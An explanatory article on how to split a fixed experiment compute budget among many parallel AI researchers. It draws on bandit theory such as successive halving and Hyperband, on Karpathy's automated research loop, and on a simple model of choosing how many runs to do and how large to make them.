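# Splitting a fixed experiment compute budget among many parallel AI researchers

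## The problem: more researchers, the same chips

People who want to improve an AI model seldom know in advance whether a change to its design or training data will help, so they train a model with the change and compare it with one that lacks it. Each test occupies computer chips for minutes, days or weeks. An AI company has a limited number of chips at any moment, but the number of people with ideas to test can grow quickly, and the number of AI agents able to do the same work can grow even faster. This raises the questions of how best to divide a fixed amount of chip time among many researchers working in parallel, and how much one more researcher adds if the amount of chip time doesn't increase.

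### What an experiment costs

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually open account of such work by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models. The company was building SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For most tests of its design, the team trained a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on 45 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They changed only one thing in each test, because if they changed two and the model improved, they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

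One such test used eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for about a day and a half. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), so this single run (one training or evaluation job) used about 288 GPU-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, at which the test would cost roughly $430 to $860.

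Training SmolLM3 took 276,480 GPU-hours, as much as 960 of those tests. The team ran more than 100 tests over the whole project. Running 100 tests at full size and full length on its 384 chips would have taken more than eight years.

So researchers mostly try ideas on proxy runs, which are smaller runs used to predict how an idea will perform at the target scale, the model size and training length at which it must finally work. They can shrink a run by training the full-size model for less time or by using a smaller model. Hugging Face trained a full-size model on 100 billion tokens instead of the final 11 trillion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a smaller model for some of its tests when developing Kimi K2. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, while the test model had 3 billion and used half a billion.

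Reasoning alone is a poor substitute for these tests. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which look like ideal training material but can make small models worse, apparently because their style is so narrow. But a proxy run only predicts the result of a larger run, and much depends on how accurate that prediction is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that a shortage of chips may hold back AI research if progress needs experiments at the largest scale, and much less so if small experiments can replace them.

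### An automated researcher at work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. An automated researcher is an AI agent that does all of this, including writing the code. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small public example, a program that has an agent do this work on a single GPU.

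The setup that Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes has three files that matter. A human writes the first, a page of instructions in ordinary English. The second holds the data preparation and the scoring, and the agent must leave it alone, which keeps the yardstick constant. The third contains the model and its training code, and here the agent may change anything it likes. It then works in a loop:

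1. It edits the training code, for instance to alter the model's shape or the size of the batches in which the model receives its data.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It checks how well the model predicts text held back from training.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else.

The five-minute limit makes very different edits comparable. A larger model may learn more from each token, but it also gets through fewer tokens in five minutes, so it does better only if the first effect outweighs the second. As Karpathy notes, though, results from one kind of chip do not carry over to another. The agent gets through about 12 runs an hour, or 100 in a night. Each run uses a twelfth of a GPU-hour, so one of Hugging Face's 288-GPU-hour tests takes as much chip time as nearly 3,500 runs.

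Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and that Karpathy then applied the 20 changes it found to a larger model. The small model was the proxy, and the larger one was a modest step towards a target scale. Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to do this with swarms of agents that tune small models together and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He says he wants to imitate a research community rather than a single PhD student. A community of agents has to share GPUs and wait for them, which a lone agent with its own GPU never has to do.

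### The budget identity

Experiment compute is the chip time that goes into testing research ideas, as distinct from training the final model, serving users or running the AI researchers themselves. However an organization spends it, one piece of bookkeeping always holds:

total budget = number of runs × average cost per run

The number of researchers does not appear in the equation, so hiring more people or starting more agents changes only who chooses the runs, and perhaps how well they choose.

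Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs for experiments. They supply 1,680,000 GPU-hours a week, enough for about 5,800 tests of 288 GPU-hours each. Suppose 100 researchers share the GPUs equally, and then the number of researchers rises to 10,000.

| Each researcher's share | 100 researchers | 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100 | 1 |
| GPU-hours per week | 16,800 | 168 |
| Tests of 288 GPU-hours | 58 a week | 1 every 12 days |
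| Time to train one SmolLM3 | about 4 months | about 32 years |

The larger group can respond in three ways.

The company can shrink the runs. If each researcher still wants 58 tests a week, each test can use only 2.9 GPU-hours. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a hundredfold cut might mean using a tenth as many of each, or 100 million parameters and 4.5 billion tokens. The company then tests a hundred times as many ideas, but on models less like the one it cares about.

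One option is to keep the runs as they were and let them queue. The 10,000 researchers then request about 583,000 tests in their first week, which take the chips 100 weeks to complete. If requests continue at that rate, the queue keeps growing.

The company can instead test a smaller share of its ideas. Each researcher keeps the 288-GPU-hour test but runs only one every 12 days, and so must drop 99 of every 100 ideas that a member of the smaller group would have tried. The company still tests 5,800 ideas in total, so any gain has to come from choosing them better from a much longer list of candidates.

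Real organizations mix the three, and they don't have to give everyone an equal share. AI companies ration chips among teams and projects. Karpathy's promotion scheme also mixes them, with very many tiny runs at the bottom and a few large ones at the top. Companies compete on the ratio of chips to people. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called having "the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage, according to AI News.

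The identity needs two qualifications. First, it counts all chip time, whether or not it produces useful calculation. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less fully than a final training run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so extra researchers who fill those gaps get more out of the same GPU-hours. Second, the budget is fixed only in the short term. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The problem still arises whenever the number of researchers grows faster than the number of chips, and copying software is much quicker than building a data center.

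### The researchers need chips too

Automated researchers, unlike human ones, run on the same sort of hardware as their experiments, and the literature is inconsistent about which of these two uses it means by "compute". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the word for inference compute, the chip time that runs the automated researchers, and warns that other work uses it for experiments. It is safer to distinguish the uses, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does by treating experimental, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. More inference compute allows more thinking, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data.

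This distinction matters when comparing agents. *AutoScientists* (2026), for example, introduces a system in which teams of agents plan experiments together, and compares it with other systems given the same GPU time for experiments. The team uses more tokens than a single agent running Karpathy's loop, because its members discuss their work. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether GPU time or tokens are scarcer.

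Automated researchers often run on the same chips as their experiments, so adding researchers shrinks the experiment budget. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a thought experiment on the Alignment Forum, supposes that an AI needs a fifth of an H100 to think at human speed. On that assumption, if the 10,000 researchers in the example above were automated, their thinking would occupy 2,000 of the 10,000 GPUs and leave 8,000 for experiments. Fifty thousand researchers would occupy the whole cluster and leave none for experiments.

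### What one more researcher adds

The marginal value of a researcher is the extra progress from adding one more while the budget stays fixed. If V(N, B) is the progress that N researchers make in a month with an experiment budget B, the marginal value is V(N + 1, B) − V(N, B). It can be tiny even when the average progress per researcher is high. Suppose 100 researchers together cut the cost of training by 10% in a month, and 101 would have cut it by 10.01%. The 100 researchers contributed an average of 0.1 percentage points each, but the 101st would have added only 0.01.

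When the 101st researcher joins the company with 10,000 GPUs and takes an equal share, it gets 99 of them, about one from each colleague. It adds the value of its own runs, minus the value of the runs they displace, plus whatever it contributes without using chips. For example, it might choose a better experiment, catch a bug before it spoils a week of work, or better interpret results that someone else already has.

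Having more researchers also differs from having faster or better ones, though discussions of automated research often conflate the three. *Slow corporations* describes hypothetical companies that have the same total compute but differ in the size, speed and talent of their workforce. Its most extreme case, AutomatedCorp, has 50 times the staff of a normal AI company, all of them world-class and working 50 times as fast. One commenter on the post objects that 1,000 parallel research groups might arrive at the same 20 insights 50 times over. According to a reply, under a harsh penalty for parallel work, in which the benefit grows only as the number of workers raised to the power 0.4, 50 times as many workers are worth about as much as a workforce 5 times as fast (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

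Making researchers faster also has a limit, because it shortens the time between runs but not the runs themselves. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

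Improving researchers differs from adding more of them, because better researchers can get more out of the same runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently an AI system uses experiment compute when it decides which experiments to run. It counts the tokens the system uses for thinking separately from the chips its experiments use. The number and quality of researchers also compete for resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a company can use extra inference compute to run more copies of an AI researcher or to give each copy more time to think. If a cleverer agent did more with a fixed set of chips, we couldn't infer from that what ten more copies of the old agent would do.

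### What each kind of evidence can show

Given a budget, a number of ideas and an estimate of how noisy the tests are, a mathematical model can give the best number of runs and the gain from one more idea. Economic models can show under what conditions fixed compute limits the progress of a whole company. But both kinds of model depend on inputs that have to be measured, such as how noisy the tests are and how easily more thinking can substitute for chips.

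Controlled experiments can measure such things, because the experimenter holds the chips constant and varies the rest. Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the most useful kind of evidence to gather. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each invents, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They concede that scale is a weakness, because finding out whether an idea works in the largest training runs requires paying for one. Most experiments therefore use small models and short tasks, and applying their results to a leading AI company is a matter of judgment.

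Studying the companies themselves provides evidence at the right scale but allows very little experimental control. Their staff and chips have grown together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Companies also rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Some ideas come from outside language research. Language models rely on residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which were largely inspired by research on images, and a count of language researchers would miss the people who did that work.

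Examples of research that needed few new chips can prove that such research is possible and show in detail how it was done, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. People write up the idea that worked on a handful of GPUs and leave out the many that failed. A discovery that took little compute may also rely on compute-heavy experiments that somebody else ran years earlier.

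## Theory: finding the best of many ideas with a fixed number of tests

A company with a list of ideas and a fixed number of tests has to decide how many tests each idea gets. Mathematicians study this decision as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each machine pays out at random around its own average, which the gambler can learn about only by pulling the machine's arm. In research, each arm is an idea and each pull is a test.

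Fixed-budget best-arm identification is the version of the problem that fits a fixed compute budget. A tester has n ideas and B tests, each using the same amount of compute. The tester picks an idea, sees a noisy score and picks again until the tests run out. The tester then names one idea and is judged only on that idea's true average score. This simplest version ignores that real companies can also choose between runs that use little compute and more informative runs that use more.

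### Why this differs from earning reward along the way

Much of the classic bandit research aims instead to collect as much reward as possible during the pulls themselves. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, the subjects are ill, so doctors want as few of them as possible to get the worse treatment. A cosmetics company tests its products before it sells any, and cares only about the quality of the one it brings to market. AI research is closer to cosmetics, because a test of a bad idea takes the same chip time as a test of a good one, and an AI company seldom uses the test model afterwards.

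Earning the most during testing and identifying the best arm call for different rules. A rule that earns well will soon put nearly all its pulls on the current favorite, and the number of pulls on the other arms grows only with the logarithm of the total. Those few pulls give little evidence about whether the runner-up is really better. Under such a rule, the chance of naming the wrong arm may fall only as a power of the number of tests, while rules built for identification make it fall exponentially. Suppose the chance of error is 10% and the company doubles its budget, B. If the error falls exponentially, doubling the budget squares it, to about 1%, but if it falls in proportion to 1/B, it only halves, to 5%.

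### Three ways to spend 1,600 tests

Suppose a company has 16 ideas and 1,600 tests. The obvious plan is to run 100 tests on each idea and pick the one with the highest average, but this gives a hopeless idea as many tests as one that could be the best.

Audibert and colleagues propose a rule called successive rejects, which divides a budget of B tests among n ideas over n − 1 phases. In each phase, the tester gives every surviving idea the same number of new tests and then drops the one with the lowest average. The idea dropped in phase k has had about (B − n) / (L × (n + 1 − k)) tests, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n keeps the total within budget. With 16 ideas, L is about 2.88. The tester drops the first idea after it has had 35 tests, the second after 37 and the third after 40. The last two have had 275 tests each when the tester chooses between them.

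Successive halving makes fewer and larger cuts. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced it under the name sequential halving. The tester divides the budget equally among log₂(n) rounds and drops the worse half of the ideas after each. Sixteen ideas need four rounds of 400 tests:

| Round | Ideas still in | New tests per idea | Tests per idea so far |
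|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

If results accumulate across rounds, the two finalists have 375 tests each, nearly four times as many as under an equal split. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the tester ranks ideas on the current round's results alone, so the finalists have 200 each. This wastes data, but the new results are free of the luck that helped an idea survive earlier rounds.

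The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so 375 tests leave about half as much error as 100. Suppose that each test is pass or fail, and that the best idea passes 70% of the time, one rival passes 60% and the other 14 pass 40%. The rival comes out ahead of the best idea about 7% of the time under an equal split. Under successive halving with accumulated results, the company names the wrong idea less than 1% of the time, including the small risk that the best idea does very badly in the first round and is dropped after 25 tests. The error rate is also below 1% under successive rejects.

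### What makes the choice hard

Finding the best idea takes more tests when other ideas are nearly as good. If μ₁ is the true average score of the best idea and μᵢ that of the i-th best, the gap between them is Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and two ideas whose true averages differ by Δ get m tests each, a standard inequality shows that the chance of the worse one having the higher measured average is at most exp(−mΔ²). To make this bound small, m has to be a few times 1/Δ², so a gap half as large needs four times as many tests.

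The hardness of the whole problem is

H₂ = max over i ≥ 2 of i / Δᵢ²

To cut the list down to fewer than i ideas, the tester must give i ideas roughly 1/Δᵢ² tests each, or i/Δᵢ² tests in total. H₂ is the largest of these totals. In the example, separating the best idea from its close rival takes 2/0.1² = 200 tests, and eliminating the other ideas takes 16/0.3² ≈ 178, so H₂ is 200. An equal split has to give every idea as many tests as the closest rival needs, which takes 16/0.1² = 1,600 tests.

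For successive halving, the chance of naming the wrong idea is at most

3 log₂(n) × exp(−B / (8 H₂ log₂ n))

The exponent matters most. Each of the log₂(n) rounds has B/log₂(n) tests, and the error becomes small once that budget is well above H₂. The 8 comes from the method of proof and makes the bound very conservative. In the example, the formula gives 12 × exp(−0.25), or about 9.3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

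Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, put the bounds for the three rules side by side. For the example, they work out as follows:

| Rule | Tests on each of the last two ideas, out of 1,600 | Budget that guarantees an error of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 | about 18,300 |
| Successive rejects | 275 | about 4,500 |
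| Successive halving | 375 | about 35,100 |

Successive halving has the weakest guarantee here, although it needs only 1,600 tests to get the error below 1%, so the constants are a poor guide to which rule to use. The formulas are more useful for showing how the required budget grows with the number of ideas. Parupudi and Ghatak conclude from them that successive rejects is better for large budgets, while successive halving scales better with the number of ideas.

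Suppose new researchers join the company and bring 16 more ideas, but no more tests. If the new ideas also pass 40% of the time, H₂ rises from 200 to 356 and the number of rounds from four to five, so the same guarantee needs 2.2 times as many tests. If the new ideas pass only 10% of the time, H₂ stays at 200, and the company needs 25% more tests, for the extra round. Bad ideas take few tests to reject, while plausible ones that fall a little short use up most of the budget. This calculation leaves out the chance that the longer list contains a better winner.

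An equal split is the best rule when there are only two ideas. It also does well when all the losing ideas are equally far behind the winner, because no early cut is then easier than the last one. Parupudi and Ghatak find that its bound is moderately better in that case. Elimination helps when the losing ideas differ a lot. In simulations by Audibert and colleagues, successive rejects clearly beat the equal split on all seven problems, which had between 4 and 30 arms. In some problems the bad arms were all alike, and in others they were in groups or evenly spaced. Audibert and colleagues also criticize successive rejects, their own rule, as too rigid, because it keeps testing an arm until the end of a phase even when that arm is plainly worse.

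### How much a cleverer rule could gain

There is a limit to what any rule can do. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that for every possible rule there is at least one problem on which the chance of error is, up to constants, no smaller than

exp(−B / (H ln n))

where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the ideas except the best. H is never much larger than H₂: at most by a factor of about ln(2n). Many people in the field had expected that a sufficiently clever rule would achieve exp(−B/H), without the logarithm, and this result shows that no rule can do so on every problem.

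The extra factor arises because the tester doesn't know how hard the problem is. A tester who knew a good upper limit on H in advance could avoid it. The factor is about 2.8 with 16 ideas and 6.9 with 1,000, so it matters, but it grows slowly. If a company already uses successive rejects, no other rule can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The company can still gain from better ideas or less noisy tests.

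Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, stress that no fixed-budget rule is best everywhere, because a rule that excels on one problem can do badly on another. They also address a practical weakness of the elimination rules, which need to know B at the start. If a company loses half its chips after the second round of the example, it has four ideas left, each tested 75 times, and no time for the remaining rounds. Their rule, Almost Tracking, works in batches. After each batch, the tester uses the scores so far to calculate what share of the tests each idea should have had, and gives the next batch to the ideas below their share. The tester can stop at any time and never discards a result. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the rule did better than both successive rejects and successive halving.

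Identifying the single best idea is also a stricter goal than most companies need. If the rival in the example passed 69% of the time instead of 60%, H₂ would be 20,000, a hundred times as high, but choosing the rival would lower the company's pass rate by only one percentage point. When two ideas are almost equally good, the problem can be extremely hard in theory, but the company should pick either one and use the tests on something else.

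### When a test is more training of the same model

In the basic theory, each test of an idea is a fresh sample, and averaging many samples removes the noise. But when testing an idea means training a model, the tester can train it for an hour, check its loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) and then decide whether to continue. A second test, or "pull", is another hour of training on the same model, and the goal is to predict its final loss.

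Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) apply successive halving to this problem in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*. Their arms are settings of hyperparameters, which are choices made before training starts, such as the step size at each update. The tester trains every setting for a short time, drops the half with the higher loss, trains the survivors further and repeats. Each survivor continues from where it stopped, so results accumulate automatically.

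Whether an early cut is safe depends on how far the curves can still move. Let γ(t) be the largest distance between a model's loss after t units of training and its final loss. If two models will end at losses of 2.0 and 2.2, their order is certain once γ(t) is below 0.1, half the gap between them. From then on neither can move far enough to change places with the other. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that successive halving finds the best setting if the budget exceeds

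2 log₂(n) × max over i ≥ 2 of i × (1 + tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the training time after which γ has fallen to half the final gap between setting i and the best one. This has the same form as the earlier hardness measure, with training time in place of 1/Δᵢ². An equal split can need as much as n × t₂, since every setting has to train for long enough to separate the closest pair.

In one of the paper's examples, the final losses of n settings are evenly spaced. Successive halving then needs a budget proportional to 4n log₂(n), while an equal split needs one proportional to n². With 16 settings, both expressions equal 256. With 1,000 settings, the equal split needs about 25 times the budget. Early stopping is therefore most useful to an organization with a very long list of candidates.

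In a test on real data with 100 settings of a kernel support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times as fast as either an equal split or successive rejects. Successive rejects was slower because it has to measure the loss more often, up to about 5,000 times for 100 settings, against about 200 for successive halving. In a task of predicting film ratings, with 64 settings, the equal split took two to eight times as long as the elimination rules. These models are tiny by today's standards, and the tests don't show how well early results predict late ones in large language models.

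Successive halving fails when learning curves cross late. In the 1,600-test example, with hours of training in place of tests, the first cut comes after 25 hours and a finalist trains for 375. Suppose one idea makes a model learn slowly at first but would overtake all the others at hour 200. Successive halving drops it at hour 25. Repeating the 25-hour run many times would not help, because the company would only get a more precise measurement of how the idea performs at hour 25, when it is still behind.

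The tester also cannot detect this problem from the curves. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that, without knowing how fast the losses settle, nobody can rule out that a discarded setting was the best. They do prove a fallback guarantee that the setting successive halving picks ends within 2 log₂(n) × γ(B / (n log₂ n)) of the best, compared with 2γ(B/n) for an equal split. In the example, these bounds are 8γ(25) and 2γ(100). The difference is modest if the curves settle steadily, but large if they stay far from their final values for the first 50 hours and settle only afterwards.

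### Hedging, and keeping the machines busy

A tester who suspects that curves may cross late can start with fewer ideas and train each for longer before the first cut. But the tester usually doesn't know how late is late enough. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, avoid having to guess by running successive halving several times with different starting points. Suppose that the longest run is 64 hours and that the tester keeps a quarter of the ideas at each cut. One set of passes could look like this:

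| Ideas at the start | Training before the first cut | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 hour | 16 ideas train for 4 hours, 4 for 16, 1 for 64 |
| 21 | 4 hours | 5 ideas train for 16 hours, 1 for 64 |
| 8 | 16 hours | 2 ideas train for 64 hours |
| 4 | 64 hours | no cut |

Each pass uses at most 256 hours. The first pass tests the most ideas, so it is likely to find the winner if short runs are a good guide. The last pass gives four ideas a full trial in case short runs are misleading. Running all the passes takes at most about four times the compute of running only the one that best suits the problem, since that pass gets roughly a quarter of the budget. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as competing methods on a variety of deep-learning and kernel-based problems.

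Both methods waste time on a large cluster because all the runs in a round have to finish before anyone can tell which ideas belong to the better half. If eight machines each train one model, and seven finish in an hour while the last takes three, the seven stand idle for two hours each, wasting 14 of the 24 machine-hours.

The asynchronous successive halving algorithm, or ASHA, removes the wait for slow runs on other machines. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced it for clusters with many machines. When a machine becomes free, the scheduler checks whether any finished run is in the top fraction of the results so far at its level. If so, the machine trains that model further. If not, it starts a new idea at the lowest level.

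ASHA promotes some of the wrong runs because it doesn't wait for the others to finish. If the first two runs to finish are poor, the better of them may move up even though it would have ranked ninth out of 16. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) notes this flaw but reports that ASHA works very well in practice, and the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) says it often does much better than the versions that wait. This makes sense when chips are scarce, because a wrong promotion wastes one longer run, whereas a slow run under the synchronous rule can hold up the whole cluster.

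### What parallel researchers gain

So far a single tester has seen every result and made every decision. With many researchers, the outcome also depends on how often they share results. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies how much faster N players can find a good arm than one player can, measured by the number of pulls each player needs. If the players share every result immediately, they can imitate a single perfect tester and go N times as fast. There is no speedup if they never share, even if they take a majority vote at the end, because each player would have to solve the whole problem alone to cast a useful vote.

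A better use of a single exchange gives a speedup of about √N. Each player takes a random sample of the arms, about 6/√N of the total, and spends half of its pulls finding the best arm in the sample and the other half testing that favorite again. Then all the players announce their favorites and scores. At least about 2√N players can be expected to name the best arm, even though most samples don't contain it. The group picks the arm with the highest average score among those named by more than √N players. Hillel and colleagues proved that no method with one exchange can achieve a speedup much greater than √N.

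*Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) extends this to more exchanges. If N players work in R rounds and share their results between rounds, the speedup is about N^((R−1)/R). In the paper's method, the players first divide the arms among themselves at random and each finds the best arm in its share, which leaves at most N arms. The players then test the remaining arms together and cut the list by the same factor in every round. With 10,000 players and four rounds, the list shrinks from 10,000 arms to 1,000, then 100, then 10, then 1.

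These papers assume that every player brings its own pulls, so a larger group can do more tests in the same time. With a fixed compute budget, N researchers have to divide B tests among themselves, and a perfect speedup of N only puts them back where one researcher with B tests would have been. Any smaller speedup means that part of the budget goes to waste. For 10,000 researchers, ignoring logarithmic factors, the results come out like this:

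| Times they share results | Speedup | Tests needed by one coordinator to do as well, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | about 460 | 5% |
| 4 | about 1,600 | 16% |
| 9 | about 4,000 | 40% |

Ten thousand researchers who share their results only once, at the end, thus use the budget about as well as one coordinator with a hundredth of it. Tao and colleagues show that about ln N rounds of sharing are enough to give N researchers a nearly perfect speedup, and that no method can achieve this with far fewer than ln N / ln ln N. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of a million is 13.8, so even a very large group needs only a modest number of rounds.

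The rounds take time, because each has to wait for the results of the one before. Suppose that each of the 1,600 tests in the example occupies eight GPUs for a day and a half, like Hugging Face's. Each round of successive halving has 400 tests, which can all run at once on 3,200 GPUs, so the four rounds take six days. A company with 12,800 GPUs could run all the tests of an equal split at once and finish in a day and a half. But a company with only 3,200 GPUs would need six days for the equal split too. When there are too few chips to run every test at once, the tests have to queue anyway, so making cuts between batches adds almost no time.

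None of the error bounds for the three rules includes the number of researchers. When sorting a given list of ideas with a given number of tests, multiple researchers can at best match a single scheduler that sees all the results, unless they improve the list or the tests.

### Ideas that differ in noise or cost

Some changes to a model give nearly the same result every time, while others make training unstable, so their scores vary widely from run to run. Lalitha and colleagues adapt successive halving to such cases by giving each idea tests in proportion to its variance, the square of the typical random error. If four ideas share 400 tests and one has four times the variance of each of the others, it gets about 229 tests and the others get about 57 each, which makes all four averages equally precise. When the variances are unknown, the method estimates them from the results so far and deliberately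 overestimates. Otherwise, an idea that had looked stable by luck might get too few tests for anyone to notice the mistake.

An idea can also perform well but exceed a limit on something else, such as how much it slows the finished model. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study a tester who sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost after each test and has to name the best idea whose true cost is below a limit. "Cost" here means a property of the idea, which for an AI company might be that slowdown, and not the compute used to test it. The limit can make the problem harder, because an idea that just exceeds it may take as many tests to exclude as a close rival does. Their method makes the probability of error fall at the fastest exponential rate possible in this setting.

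Parupudi and Ghatak consider testing several ideas in the same run. With 16 ideas, the tester forms four overlapping groups of up to eight, based on the binary digits of each idea's number. The tester then tests the ideas in each group together and judges whether the group contains the best one. Each idea belongs to a different combination of groups, so the four answers identify the best idea. This may be a way around Hugging Face's rule of changing only one thing per test.

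However, its conditions are severe. The result of a group test must be the simple average of its members' results, but changes to a model can strengthen or cancel each other. The best idea must also be well ahead of the others, which must be nearly equal. With 16 ideas, the gap between the best and the runner-up must be more than seven-eighths of the gap between the best and the worst.

### What the model leaves out

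All these rules assume that testing one idea reveals nothing about the others. In practice, ideas are related. If a larger batch size helps, a slightly larger one probably helps too, and a researcher who knows this can skip some tests. Bayesian optimization uses these relations by fitting a statistical model to past results, which improves the choice of what to test next. Jamieson and Talwalkar regard it as a complement to successive halving, which improves the choice of how long to test each setting.

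Interactions between ideas can also make the search harder. Two changes may each help alone but hurt together, or one may be useless without the other. A list of 16 changes contains 120 pairs and 65,536 combinations, and successive halving could drop one member of an excellent pair in the first round. Also, a company usually wants several improvements that work together, whereas the theory is about finding the single best one. Karpathy, for example, kept 20 changes. Audibert and colleagues left the problem of recommending several arms for later work.

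The other large simplification is the assumption that the list of ideas is complete before the first test. In practice, researchers think of new ideas when they see results. A failed run may reveal a bug, or show that a method works on one kind of data and suggest why. In Karpathy's loop, each new edit starts from the best version so far, so the set of arms changes with every success. The value of an early test therefore includes the better ideas it leads to, and a rule based only on the current list may stop testing a puzzling failure too soon.

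## Theory: how many experiments, and how large

Successive halving takes the list of ideas and the size of a test as given, but an AI company chooses both. With the same chips, it can train a tiny model for each of 1,000 ideas or a large model for each of ten. Results from the large models are a better guide to how the ideas will perform at the target scale.

A small mathematical model can show which plan is better and when extra ideas stop helping. Its numbers are invented for illustration. It starts with the simplest case, in which every idea gets one run and there are no later rounds.

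### A one-stage model

A company with a compute budget B can do n = B/c runs if each run uses an amount c. Each run tests a different idea, and the company adopts the idea with the best result. How much better this idea is than an average one depends on three factors.

One is the spread of the ideas, s, the standard deviation of their true gains. If all the ideas are about equally good, s is small and there is little to gain from choosing among them.

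Another is the predictive correlation, r(c), which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the results of runs costing c track the true gains. If results and true gains both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, an idea whose result is z standard deviations above average has an expected true gain of r(c) × z × s. With r = 0.6, a result two standard deviations above average has an expected true gain of only 1.2s. The rest of the apparent gain is probably luck, or an effect that disappears in larger models.

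The last factor is a(n), the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It shows how far the best of n results typically stands above the average result. Multiplying the three factors gives

expected true gain = s × r(c) × a(B/c)

The function a(n) grows very slowly. The largest of n draws lies near the level u that only one draw in n exceeds. The chance of exceeding u shrinks roughly as exp(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives u ≈ √(2 ln n).

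Suppose that the budget is 1,000 and that r is 0.3 for a run costing 1, 0.6 for a run costing 10 and 0.9 for a run costing 100:

| Plan | r | a(n) | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small runs | 0.3 | 3.24 | 0.97s |
| 100 medium runs | 0.6 | 2.51 | 1.51s |
| 10 large runs | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.39s |

The 100 medium runs give the best result. Going from 1,000 runs to 100 lowers a(n) by 23%. An increase in r from 0.3 to 0.39 would offset that, and r rises to 0.6. Going from 100 runs to 10 lowers a(n) by 39%. r would have to reach 0.98 to offset that, but it rises only to 0.9.

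### The best run size

Making each run 1% more expensive leaves the company with about 1% fewer runs. Since a(n) is roughly √(2 ln n), this lowers a(n) by about 1/(2 ln n) percent. The company should therefore keep enlarging its runs until a 1% rise in c raises r by only about

1 / (2 ln(B/c)) percent

This threshold is 0.07% with 1,000 runs, 0.11% with 100 and 0.22% with 10. The fewer runs the company has left, the more accuracy it must gain to justify giving up another.

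The rule depends on an approximation that is poor for short lists. If r rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in cost, as in the table, the rule recommends about 21 runs costing 48 each, while the exact optimum is about 45 runs costing 22 each. This error does little harm, because the rule's plan gains 1.52s and the optimum gains 1.55s, and any number of runs from 20 to 100 gains at least 1.50s. Using √(2 ln n) to compare the plans in the table does more harm, because the ten large runs would then appear to win. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tabulate exact values of a(n) and show that √(2 ln n) overestimates all of them. At n = 10 it gives 2.15 instead of 1.54.

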